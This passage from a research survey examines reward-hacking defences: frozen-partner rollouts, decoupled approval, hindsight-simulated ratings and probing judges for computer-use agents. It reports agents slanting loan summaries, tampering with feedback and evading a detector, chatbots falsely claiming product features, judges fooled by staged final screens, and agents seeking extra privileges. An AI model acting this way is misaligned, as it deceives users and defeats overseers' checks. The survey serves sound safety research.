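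The result is consistent with the theorem about MONA's incentives, which assumes that an action's approval does not depend on later states. With a rollout, the summary affects the simulated decision, which determines the approval, so the agent has an incentive to control that decision.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the result as the return of multi-step hacking because the harm takes two steps to appear. But the rollout includes the later decision in the first step's reward, so for training purposes the result is closer to a single-step hack, which MONA does not prevent.

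The trial worked in the sense that it credited an approach nobody had designed or explained, because the approach got results. But those were the wrong results to reward, and the trial did nothing to correct that. The experiment measured scores and dependence on nationality, not novelty, so it can't show how often a rollout would credit a useful strategy that a rater would miss.

### What freezing the partner changes

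Freezing the decision-maker does prevent one kind of hack. In ordinary RL, the same agent writes the summary and reads it, and training changes how it does both, so it can develop a private code. A frozen decision-maker never learns the code, so the agent gets no reward for using one.

Farquhar and colleagues found signs of both kinds of signalling when they had a frozen model make decisions from their trained agents' summaries and compared its score with the agent's own. Early in ordinary RL, the frozen model did nearly as well as the agent, which suggests that the summaries exploited habits the frozen model already had. The gap then widened to about half the agent's score. The researchers think the agent had found a better hack, which made its signals easier for itself to read but harder for an outsider.

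The MONA agents also had a gap of that size, so the gap alone is not a sign of hacking. Their summaries were neutral, but they had learned to make good decisions from them and the frozen model had not. Only the test of changing the nationality shows whether an agent has learned to decide well or to read its own hints.

Freezing the partner therefore removes the benefit of coordinating with the agent's future self but leaves the benefit of steering the partner. It may even make steering easier, since a frozen model can't learn to discount a misleading tone, however often the agent uses it. (This last point is an inference, because the researchers did not compare frozen partners with ones that learn to resist.)

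Some developers want this kind of steering. In *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025), a small model learns to write advice for a larger one that stays unchanged, and earns reward based on how well the larger model then does. *Beyond Experience Retrieval* (2026) uses a similar reward, scoring each piece of guidance a model writes by whether a frozen model succeeds at the task after reading it. An adviser trained this way can earn reward for advice that no person would have thought to give. The loan experiment shows what an adviser can learn from such a reward when the measure of success is slightly wrong.

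A frozen partner also limits which discoveries the agent can make. An unfamiliar action gets credit only if the partner can collect the benefit, and in the earlier example the partner would earn 3 where the agent would earn 10. As the agent improves, a fixed partner will be unable to benefit from more of its good ideas. Developers could occasionally replace the partner with a recent copy of the agent, but this would move them towards simulation with the agent's own policy. Each new copy would be able to read any signals the agent had learned to read since the last one.

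Freezing a reward model, which learns to predict how much reward an action deserves, has a similar limit. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) froze such a model so that it could not learn to value a hack. This prevented hacking when the model had already captured the true reward, but the agent still hacked when it had not. The setting is quite different from the loan experiment, but in both cases freezing kept the evaluator from getting worse and did not correct its existing faults.

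### Decoupled approval, an earlier way to separate the agent from its feedback

Farquhar and colleagues relate their frozen rollouts to decoupled approval. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed this method for agents that can interfere with their own feedback. Suppose an agent can press a button that raises every score the overseer enters. If the agent presses it, even an overseer who disapproves will appear to give a high score, because the agent has already pressed the button when the overseer enters the score.

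One solution is for the agent to describe each action and wait for a score before carrying it out. Decoupled approval has much the same effect without the wait. At each step, the agent's policy picks two actions independently. The agent carries out one, and the overseer scores the other, called the query. Training uses only that score.

Suppose the agent does its job half the time and presses the button the other half. Doing the job deserves a score of 1, while pressing the button deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the overseer enters. If the overseer scores the action that the agent takes, the job gets 1 and the button gets 10. With decoupling, the agent presses the button half the time whichever action the overseer is scoring, so each score rises by 5 on average. The job then averages 6 and the button 5, so training favours the job.

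The general argument is short. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval for query $k$ in state $s$, and let $c$ be the amount that tampering adds. The gradient $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ is the direction in which to change the policy to make $k$ more likely. Training moves the policy in this direction in proportion to the observed score, so the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

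The second term splits into a product because $c$ depends on the action taken, and the policy picks that action independently of the query. The product's last factor is always zero, since a policy can't make all its actions more likely at once. So on average, the tampering doesn't affect what the agent learns.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D game about collecting apples, in which the distance between two movable blocks recorded the agent's feedback. An agent trained with ordinary RL tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. Training on approval one step at a time, without decoupling, reduced this to 18%, and decoupling reduced it further to 6%. An agent that received its true reward directly, and so had nothing to gain from tampering, also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes. The decoupled agent scored 13.7 in the game, close to that agent's 14.8. These results are for one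 of two learning algorithms. With the other, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

Those results depended on very accurate approval, which came from a network that had already learned the game from the true rewards. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a person could have supplied it. Decoupling also makes a human overseer's job harder, because they must judge actions that the agent never takes, without anyone seeing the results. Like MONA, the method credits an unfamiliar action only if the overseer already knows its value.

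The argument also requires tampering to raise the score equally for every query. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail if an action raises the score only for queries about that same action. A slanted loan summary has a very similar effect, because it sways only the frozen model's decision about that summary, and this decision determines the summary's score. Having the agent submit one summary for scoring and use another would not help, because the submitted summary would still sway the model that scored it. This comparison is an inference, as neither group of researchers combined the two methods.

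### What a safer trial would need

The most direct improvement would be to reward the right result. If the researchers had scored the frozen model's decisions by cash flow alone, the agent would have gained nothing by slanting the summaries by nationality. But they would have known what to change because they had built the hack themselves, and an overseer who could specify the right result for every task would have little need for approval.

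A second approach would limit how the agent can influence its partner. Another model could restate each summary in a standard form before the frozen model read it, which might remove the tone but keep the facts. The overseer could also use several different partners and reward the agent only for what worked with all of them. Farquhar and colleagues tested neither idea. An agent could still slant a restated summary through its choice of facts, and partners with similar training would probably respond to tone in similar ways.

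The reward could discourage messages that work for the wrong reasons. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), a teacher model earns reward when its explanation makes a student model more likely to produce the correct solution. The teacher could achieve this by repeating the solution, so the reward includes a second term that favours explanations in which each step makes sense given the question and the student's existing knowledge. A similar term might catch a loan summary that contained an outright giveaway, but it would be less likely to catch one that persuaded through its tone while keeping every sentence plausible.

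Changing an irrelevant detail and repeating the trial is the only safeguard with direct support from the loan experiment, where it exposed the hack under both ordinary RL and frozen rollouts. But the overseer has to know which detail should be irrelevant, and may not if the strategy is really unfamiliar. Making the test part of the reward is also risky. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every case of tampering by a previously unseen agent, then penalised a new agent whenever the detector fired. The new agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. They suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system, which would also be a good use for the nationality test. If the test is kept out of the reward, the agent has no direct incentive to beat it, although developers who retrained until an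 agent passed would bring back some of that incentive.

An overseer could also study why an unfamiliar action succeeded in the sandbox, instead of just passing on the trial's score, and approve the action only if the explanation held up. As with Move 37, people can come to understand a strategy after seeing it work, even if they couldn't beforehand. A slanted summary might fail this inspection, because nothing in the applicant's finances would explain why the decision came out right. But the agent would still gain from outcomes that looked good to the overseer, and an overseer who has just watched a strategy succeed may accept the explanation too readily.

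## Rating advice after seeing its simulated consequences

The loan experiment used the result of the simulated decision directly in the reward. An overseer could instead look at the simulated outcome and then decide how much reward the action deserves. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained advice-giving chatbots this way in *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), and their results are the best evidence so far that simulated outcomes can improve a reward.

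### Why ratings given on the spot reward optimism

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The raters usually judge a conversation as soon as it ends. But the quality of advice depends on what happens when someone follows it, so raters have to predict the result, and much of what they know comes from the chatbot. The chatbot can therefore get a better rating by giving better advice, but it can also use a single-step hack and make the rater more optimistic about bad advice.

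One shopper in the experiments wanted the cheapest television that could play 3D films. Two sets could, at $1,807 and $1,475. The listing for a third, at $953, didn't specify whether it could. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the shopper that all three could, and the shopper chose the $953 set. A chatbot trained with hindsight pointed out the missing information and recommended the $1,475 set.

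Several of the same researchers later measured how common such claims become. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared what a chatbot said about the cheapest product before and after training on immediate satisfaction. When the chatbot had no information about the feature the shopper wanted, the share of replies claiming that the product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the chatbot had information that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. After training, the chatbot's claims no longer tracked the facts, though its own probability estimates suggest that it had not become confused about them.

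### Simulating the decision and its result

RLHS adds a simulation between the conversation and the rating:

1. A simulated user talks to the chatbot, then buys one of three products or nothing.
2. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens in the world, simulates the result, such as whether the product has the required feature.
3. The rater sees this result along with the conversation and says which of two chatbots gave the better service.
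4. Training makes the chatbot's replies more like the preferred ones.

The difference from ordinary ratings is easy to state formally. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world, and $U(s,z)$ the benefit the user gets on average by acting on that state of mind in that world. The two kinds of rating estimate

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[U(s,z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\,[U(s,z)]$$

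In the first, $s$ comes from the rater's beliefs $b$, which the conversation has shaped. In the second, $s$ comes from the world model $P$, whose information $w$ need not include the conversation.

Suppose a shop's only television has a 10% chance of having the feature a shopper needs. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and leaving empty-handed 0. If the chatbot admits that the feature is unlikely, the shopper leaves, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it persuades the shopper that the chance is 95%, the shopper buys. The foresight value is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the false claim scores higher than the honest answer. The hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

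Liang and colleagues tested two amounts of hindsight. With partial hindsight, the rater learns only some of the outcome, typically whether the chosen product meets the requirement. With oracle hindsight, the rater gets all the information, including what the user passed up.

Partial hindsight allows deception by omission. In one case, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 one did. The shopper bought it, and it had adjustable racks, so the outcome didn't reveal that the shopper had overpaid by $180.

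### Satisfaction and usefulness in the experiments

The main experiments used an online marketplace, with smaller ones on restaurant recommendations and course advice. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as the user, the rater and the world model. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task and tried two training methods, PPO and DPO. PPO trains a reward model on the comparisons and then runs RL against it, while DPO trains the chatbot on the comparisons directly.

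Each shopper's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the $950 dishwasher scored 770/950, or about 0.81.

After PPO on immediate ratings, Llama-2-7B's average satisfaction score was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. At least 71% of the shoppers must therefore have bought something unsuitable, which was worse than buying nothing. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18, a large improvement but only slightly better than buying nothing. Oracle hindsight brought satisfaction and utility even closer together. In the other two tasks, immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility.

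Training with hindsight also helped outside shopping. Llama-3-8B was trained only on the marketplace, but its average score on a set of tests for made-up information rose from 0.44 before training to 0.50 after training with hindsight. After training on immediate ratings, it averaged 0.43.

Because a language model had done all the rating, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people to try the finished chatbots. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios with a chatbot trained either on immediate ratings or on ratings made with partial hindsight. They rated the chatbot once after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

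| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the purchase) | 64% | 23% |

Before seeing the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so training on those ratings would have done little to favor the honest one. The study is limited because the shopping requirements were assigned, the chatbots' replies were written in advance, and no human ratings were used in training. In a separate check of only ten scenarios, the model rater's judgment matched that of the majority of 30 people every time.

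Showing the rater the consequence seems to matter, not just simulating the user's choice. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on which of two sales pitches, campaign messages or social media posts a simulated audience preferred, without showing the audience what followed. Harmful behaviour, such as misrepresenting products, increased in nine of ten comparisons. In sales the absolute rates stayed low, rising from 0.91% to 1.43% of pitches for one model. Their setup differs from RLHS in many ways, so comparing the two is not a controlled test.

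In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to consequences for society. A model generates chains of events that might follow from a piece of advice, describes how they would affect particular groups, and revises the advice accordingly. They then used DPO to train the chatbot to prefer the revised version. The revised answers won more than 70% of comparisons with other methods' answers on existing safety tests. No rater judged the original advice in hindsight, so the result supports simulating consequences more than it supports RLHS itself.

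### How far ahead the rater has to see

Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach ideal ones as the rater sees further ahead. Suppose the reward at each step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and the discount $\gamma$ is below 1. If the rater sees $N$ steps of consequences, the estimated difference between two policies is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

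With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is 9 for a rater who sees no later steps, about 3.1 after ten steps and less than 0.05 after fifty. The theorem assumes a Boltzmann-rational rater, who makes mistakes but chooses the better outcome more reliably when the gap is larger. With enough steps, such a rater chooses as reliably as one who sees every step.

This result is about cutting the future short, and it assumes the consequences shown are correct. For simulators that make mistakes, Liang and colleagues argue separately that if the world model isn't given the conversation, its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the facts. When they used Llama-2-7B as its own world model, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

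The argument works for any given purchase, but the chatbot also influences which purchase the user makes. If the simulator overrates one brand, training will reward steering users towards it, even though the chatbot cannot change the simulator's ratings. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies the general problem, defining a simulator as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. When an agent can choose from a large enough range of policies, such reversals are essentially unavoidable unless the simulator ranks every policy correctly or rates them all equally. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead the agent plans, within which a weaker guarantee against exploitation holds. A longer simulation therefore includes more of the advice's consequences, but the simulator's errors can also affect the rating more.

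### Which unfamiliar advice gets credit

Raters who see the simulated consequences of advice can reward advice they would have rated poorly beforehand. For example, an adviser might tell a student to delay a popular machine-learning course and take a dull statistics course first. A rater might consider this unhelpful, then change their mind after seeing the simulated student pass the machine-learning course easily. The rater doesn't need to predict this benefit, but the simulator must model how the statistics course prepares the student for machine learning. If it checks only whether each course matches the student's stated interests, the advice will look just as bad after the simulation.

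The experiments don't directly test this for unfamiliar strategies, because they measured usefulness and truthfulness, not novelty. The closest case is an honest but disappointing answer, such as telling a shopper that none of the available products is suitable. Raters undervalue that answer at first and correct their ratings after seeing its consequences, but it is hardly an unfamiliar strategy. Its consequences are also easy to simulate, since the simulator only has to compare a product with a requirement. A language model that has learned what usually happens is likely to be least reliable when simulating strategies that nobody has tried.

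### The case for foresight

Farquhar and colleagues describe RLHS as a remedy for sycophancy, which is a single-step hack. They object that hindsight feedback invites multi-step hacks, and give their loan rollout as an example. For future superhuman systems, they think it is safer to keep approval independent of outcomes and address single-step hacks through scalable oversight, meaning methods that help overseers tell good behaviour from bad.

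The two sets of results are compatible because hindsight corrects a rater's mistaken predictions but not a mistaken idea of what counts as success. Hindsight made the chatbot more honest in the marketplace, which rewarded the right result, a suitable product at a low price, whereas the loan experiment rewarded the wrong one.

Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* describes the same dilemma for an AI that runs scientific experiments. Rewarding statistically significant results encourages false discoveries, but an overseer who rewards only following the registered plan may leave the agent unable to discover anything.

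Rating advice in hindsight works better when plans are short. In the marketplace, each conversation led to one purchase, so the chatbot had little chance to arrange a misleading outcome over several steps. An agent that works for weeks would have a much greater chance. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex processes with many stages would need a more adaptive kind of simulation, but they haven't tested one.

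Liang and colleagues expect hindsight to work better as world models improve, but simulations of people may not improve automatically. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative and rarely objected to the agent's mistakes, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to people, whereas people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better simulators.

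The consequences of sales advice may be especially hard to simulate. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) draws on 2,790 real sales conversations with known outcomes. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers, and the simulation was least accurate for customers who decided not to buy. A chatbot trained with such simulated customers would learn too little about the downsides of pressing people too hard.

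Foresight becomes more attractive when the agent can influence what the simulator shows. Keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt prevents the agent from influencing the simulation directly, but the agent can still influence it through the user's decisions, which advice is meant to affect. Varying the simulated user may help. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a nearly deterministic simulated user kept scoring well with that user while its performance with other simulators deteriorated. An agent trained with a more varied user held up better. Variation makes one simulator's quirks harder to exploit, but it doesn't help with a mistake that all the simulators share.

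A rater who judges advice on the spot relies on foresight, and MONA by itself would not stop a chatbot from telling that rater a convincing lie. An overseer who could read the product listings would catch the claim about 3D films without simulating anything. Statements that are true but misleading are harder to catch. In the marketplace, Liang and colleagues found that these became more common after training on immediate satisfaction, and that the average loss of utility associated with them nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89. An overseer who checked each sentence against the listings could approve all of them, but a simulated purchase might show that the shopper ended up with the wrong product.

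## Judges that run their own checks on a computer-use agent's work

A judge that can open the product listings can check whether a television plays 3D films instead of predicting or simulating the answer. Researchers have built such judges for agents that operate computers and phones as people do, by looking at the screen, tapping and typing. When the agent stops, the device is still in the state the agent left it in, so the judge can open an app, read a file or look up a setting before deciding on the reward.

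Most automatic judges for these agents read only a log of the run, usually the list of actions and some screenshots. As Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a screen shows only part of a device's state, which also includes files, databases and the memory of each app. A log of screenshots therefore omits part of that state too.

### An unusual route to an ordinary result

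*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to turn on a phone's Bluetooth. Instead of using the Bluetooth switch, the agent taps "Pair new device", which also turns Bluetooth on. A general-purpose language model that read the log didn't know this and misjudged the run. A judge that uses a probe, meaning a check on the device itself, doesn't need to know this because it only has to check whether Bluetooth is on.

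*Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. An agent updated a spreadsheet with a typed command instead of editing the cells, and the open window didn't refresh. GPT-5.5 judged from the outdated screenshot that the agent had failed. When the same model could use tools, it read the file, found the new values and credited the agent.

In both cases the judge could reward a method it didn't understand, much as the rules of Go rewarded Move 37, but it still had to check for the right result. Shi and colleagues report that their judge's remaining errors came mainly from checking for the wrong thing, for example because it read the instruction too literally. A probe can therefore credit an unfamiliar route to an expected result more easily than it can credit an unexpected result that serves the user just as well.

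The researchers chose these cases as illustrations and did not count how often agents take unusual routes. Their experiments measured whether a judge's verdict was correct, but not whether the judge recognised a novel strategy.

### ProRe: sending a second agent to look

ProRe divides the judging between a reasoner, which is a general-purpose language model, and an evaluator agent that is good at operating phones.

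1. The reasoner reads the task and writes a short probing task. If the original task was to take a photo, the probing task is to find the most recent photo in the gallery.
2. After the first agent finishes, the evaluator agent carries out the probing task on the same device.
3. The evaluator agent summarises both the original run and its own findings as short claims.
4. The reasoner discards irrelevant claims, compares the rest and decides whether the task succeeded.

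The evaluator agent was better at looking for a task's results than at doing the task. On AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in phone apps, it completed 66.7% of the probing tasks but only 53.6% of the original ones, and the probing tasks took 6.2 steps on average, compared with 14.7 for the originals. This supports Farquhar and colleagues' reply to Byrnes that evaluating work is easier than producing it, at least for tasks whose results are easy to find.

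Averaged over three agents, ProRe's verdicts matched the benchmark's own checks 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the best log-reading judge. ProRe's lead varied from 1.5 to 5.2 points across three Android benchmarks. It cost about 6 cents per task, while the other judges cost 1 to 2 cents. But running the agent costs much more than judging it, and Dai and colleagues estimate that collecting 1,000 correctly identified successes would cost about the same with ProRe as with the other judges.

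Most of this improvement came from catching failures that a log-reader would accept, rather than from crediting successes it would miss. In a test of ProRe's components, adding well-chosen probes cut wrong acceptances from 7.7% of runs to 3.4%, while wrong rejections stayed at 3.4%. When a generic question replaced the reasoner's probing tasks, wrong rejections rose to 7.9%. A judge that looks in the wrong place can find no evidence of success and wrongly conclude that the agent failed.

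Shi and colleagues saw the same problem with a smaller model, which missed many more successes when it explored the screen freely than when it judged from screenshots alone. Its accuracy rose to 85.0% when it was given a list of conditions to check and tools for reading files and settings. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested eleven judge models on much longer tasks and found that tools did not consistently help any of them spot subtle failures.

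Dai and colleagues did not train an agent with ProRe, but Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) did in *Agentic Reward Modeling*. They compared ProRe with their own judge, VAGEN. VAGEN starts with the final screenshot, looks back through earlier ones if that is inconclusive, and probes the device only if the screenshots aren't enough. The untrained agent completed 22.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. Training with ProRe's verdicts raised this to 30.5%, and training with VAGEN's to 34.3%.

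### SeekJudge: questioning the recording

A judge can also investigate without touching the device. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches the recorded screenshots and was designed for long runs in which the decisive detail is easy to overlook. To demonstrate the problem, the researchers always gave an existing judge the one screenshot that settled whether the run had succeeded, then added others from the same run. The extra screenshots made the judge accept more failed runs, and the share of its acceptances that were correct fell from 56% to 45%. Adding meaningless images did not have this effect.

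SeekJudge first turns the whole run into a text timeline that describes each action and what changed on the screen. One part of the system reads the timeline and generates a specific question about a single screenshot, and another part answers it by examining that screenshot. They repeat this for up to eight rounds. The judge then scores the run on seven scales and assigns every step to one of nine classes. A single small model with 9 billion parameters does all of this, at about a hundredth of the cost of using a large commercial model as a judge.

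On a public, human-labelled benchmark, SeekJudge had an F1 score of 76.6 out of 100. F1 falls when a judge accepts failures or misses successes. A judge that read many screenshots at once scored 62.6, and hand-written rules scored 67.1. The rules recognised only 56% of the runs that people considered successful, because a rule can't list every acceptable answer. So even an automatic check of outcomes under-rewards solutions its author didn't anticipate.

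Wan and colleagues then used different rewards to train two agents in three kinds of software. After training with SeekJudge, the agents completed an average of 29.8% of new tasks, compared with 26.5% after training with the benchmark's own rules. The final scoring also used those rules, which makes the result more impressive.

However, SeekJudge's training reward could count against an unusual route. It deducts 0.05 for each step that the judge considers outside "the correct workflow", and adds 0.15 for a step that completes part of the task. An ordinary step gets 0. The reward for the run is its overall score plus twice the average step score. Suppose that two agents complete a task in ten steps, one by the usual route and the other with nine steps that the judge doesn't recognise as part of the correct workflow. Their step terms are

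$$2 \times \frac{0.15}{10} = 0.03 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2 \times \frac{0.15 - 9 \times 0.05}{10} = -0.06$$

Even a difference of 0.09 can matter, because training compares eight attempts at the same task and rescales their rewards by how much they vary. If all eight succeeded with the same overall score and only one took the unusual route, that attempt would score about two and a half standard deviations below the average, and training would strongly discourage it even though it had worked. In practice the overall scores also vary, which weakens the effect. The researchers did not test how the judge classifies unusual routes that succeed. Adding the step scores did raise success on new tasks in one kind of software, from 33.6% to 38.8%.

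SeekJudge could credit the Bluetooth agent only if a screenshot showed that Bluetooth had come on. If the evidence is in a file that the agent never opened, a judge can't find it by asking more questions about the recording.

### VeriCUA: learning when to look

Probing every run is slow, so a judge should do it only when the log leaves doubt. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to make that decision. It reads the task, the actions and the latest screenshots, then writes three to five conditions for success and marks each as met, violated or uncertain. If it can't reach a verdict, a separate frozen model inspects the device to check the uncertain conditions and reports back. The judge can request up to two rounds of inspection.

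What a judge checks matters as much as when it checks. In one task, an agent had to add notes to every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, asked for a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict. The trained judge asked the probe to look for a slide without notes, since a single one would show that the agent had failed.

A script determined whether the agent had succeeded before the probe touched anything, and the judge earned reward according to this record:

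| Judge's verdict | Without probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |

Failing to reach a verdict earned −1.0.

These numbers determine when probing is worthwhile. Let $p$ be the chance that the judge is right from the log alone and $q$ the chance that it is right after probing. The expected rewards are

$$p - 0.7(1-p) = 1.7p - 0.7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7q - 0.3(1-q) = q - 0.3$$

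so probing pays when $q > 1.7p - 0.4$. If probing would make the judge right 90% of the time, it should probe whenever its chance of being right without it is below about 76%. Above about 82%, even a perfect probe isn't worth its cost. A judge trained this way has no reason to check a run that already looks convincing, which is a weakness if the agent learns to make failed runs look convincing.

The trained judge, a model with 4 billion parameters, agreed with the scripts 74.1% of the time on average across desktop, phone and web tasks, compared with 69.6% for the same model without the training and 65.2% for the best log-reading judge. On the desktop tasks, the trained judge's agreement fell from 82.0% to 74.1% when it couldn't probe. It used about half as much computation for probing as GPT-5.4 did in the same role.

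The effect on agents was smaller. Wang and colleagues gave an agent four attempts at each of 280 tasks. The share of tasks it completed at least once rose from 43.9% before training to 47.1% after training with VeriCUA, a gain of nine tasks. On the 74 tasks that combined several applications, which were absent from training, the gain was four tasks.

Because VeriCUA is trained to agree with scripts, it may also learn to reject good work that the scripts reject. When Cui and colleagues checked the runs that VAGEN had accepted from one strong agent, scripts confirmed 79.2% of them, while people confirmed 94.0%.

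### What a check of the result leaves out

All three judges reward outcomes, so they can credit a route that nobody understands, but they can also credit one that passes the check without completing the task. For example, ProRe has a probing task to check whether an agent took a photo. The agent could instead copy an old picture into the gallery with a new date, and a probe that looked only for the most recent photo would find the copy.

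The hack could also take several steps. An agent could plant misleading evidence early on for the probe to find at the end, and the training runs described here would reinforce this because they credit every step with the final result, as ordinary RL does.

An agent can also complete its task while causing harm that nobody checks for. One of ProRe's tasks is to delete an expense called "Rental Income", and the probe searches the app for that entry, so an agent that erased every expense would pass. Real agents make less extreme versions of this mistake. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 12.8% of successful runs in simulated office work also changed something that the user had not authorised. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes highly capable agents that tried to give themselves extra privileges when they got stuck, and a run that used up all of a computer's storage to make progress on a task.

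The log may show a harmful action even if the final state looks normal. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends a separate pass through the log for side effects, since nobody can list them all in advance. A judge could use the final state to decide whether the task succeeded and the log to decide whether the agent did anything else it shouldn't have. It would have to flag harmful steps rather than unfamiliar ones, or it would bring back the bias against unusual routes.

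### Probes that change the evidence

A probe can also alter the result it is meant to measure. If the evaluator agent checked whether Bluetooth was on by tapping "Pair new device", it would turn Bluetooth on and then find it on. ProRe tries to prevent this kind of error by instructing the evaluator agent not to report that the original agent saved a file if the evaluator itself pressed "Save" while investigating.

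A judge's probing can disturb the environment enough to affect a benchmark. Shi and colleagues replayed 321 runs and used scripts to determine which had succeeded. The scripts counted 171 successes when judges only viewed screenshots, but 152 after GPT-5.5 had probed the environment. Replays can vary on their own, but the researchers say that probing judges may have changed what they were inspecting. Because the scripts ran after the probes, a judge that broke a completed task and then reported a failure would have counted as correct. VeriCUA avoids this in training by recording the outcome before the judge probes.

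Cui and colleagues tried limiting VAGEN to actions that don't change important evidence, such as reading files. This let them run several checks on one device without resetting it, and taking a majority vote improved accuracy. But read-only checks can't test whether something works when used, and some settings are hard to reach without risking a change.

The agent also influences the evidence, because it decides what is on the screen when it stops. A judge such as VAGEN, which can stop after viewing the final screenshot, may never run its own checks if the agent finishes on a convincing page. VAGEN removes the agent's stated plans and reasoning from the log, leaving a summary of what the agent saw and did. VeriCUA instructs its judge not to treat the agent's claim to have finished as evidence. Neither measure prevents an agent from learning which final screen gets the best verdict.

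Cui and colleagues describe SmartSnap, which gives the agent even more control by training it both to do the task and to verify the result. This may make good evidence easier to find, but it also gives the agent the opportunity and the incentive to leave out unfavourable evidence.

### Testing an action before taking it

A probe could instead test an action that the agent has proposed but not yet taken. The judge would copy the device, take the action in the copy, inspect the result and set the reward before the agent acted on the real device. In the Bluetooth example, it would tap "Pair new device" in the copy, see that Bluetooth had turned on, and approve the tap. An action that deleted the user's files would delete them only in the copy.

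This design differs from checking a finished run, and ProRe, SeekJudge and VeriCUA don't use it. The closest is an optional ProRe feature that repeats a finished run on several simulated phones so that different evaluator agents can probe it at the same time. By then, the actions have already happened on the original device.

Copying a device accurately is also hard. Wang and colleagues note that repeating an agent's actions may lead to a different state, and that two devices can show the same screen while differing in details such as unsaved edits. For their evaluation, they kept only runs that gave the same result in six repetitions. Copying the whole state of a virtual computer is more reliable, but Cui and colleagues found that it was slow and used a lot of storage. Neither method can copy the outside world, so a test could show that a message was ready to send but not how its recipient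 would reply.

Testing one action at a time could keep MONA's protection against multi-step hacks, as long as the judge inspects only the action's immediate result. The agent could still plant false evidence in a single step. The test would also credit only benefits that appear immediately, which works for the Bluetooth example but not for the first step of a long, unusual plan. To credit that step, someone would have to continue the task in the copy, and the loan experiment showed how that can bring hacking back.

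### Whether agents learn to fool the judge

The training results so far are mildly reassuring. Agents trained with VAGEN, ProRe and VeriCUA all improved on tests that scripts scored independently of the judge. When Shi and colleagues used their probing judge instead of scripts during training, the final success rate was 34.0%, compared with 34.9% with scripts. These scores should have been lower if the agents had mostly learned to fool their judges. But an agent can become more capable while also learning some hacks, and these tests won't reveal side effects that their scripts don't check.

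Wan and colleagues measured the problem more directly by scoring each attempt throughout training with both the judge that supplied the reward and the benchmark's rules. If the judge's pass rate rises faster than the rules' pass rate, the agent may be learning to satisfy the judge without doing the task. With CUAJudge, which reads many screenshots at once, the judge's pass rate rose by 30.1 points and the rules' by only 5.1. With SeekJudge, the increases were 13.7 and 9.5 points. The rules sometimes reject good work, so the gap doesn't measure hacking alone, but a 25-point difference is hard to explain by those mistaken rejections.

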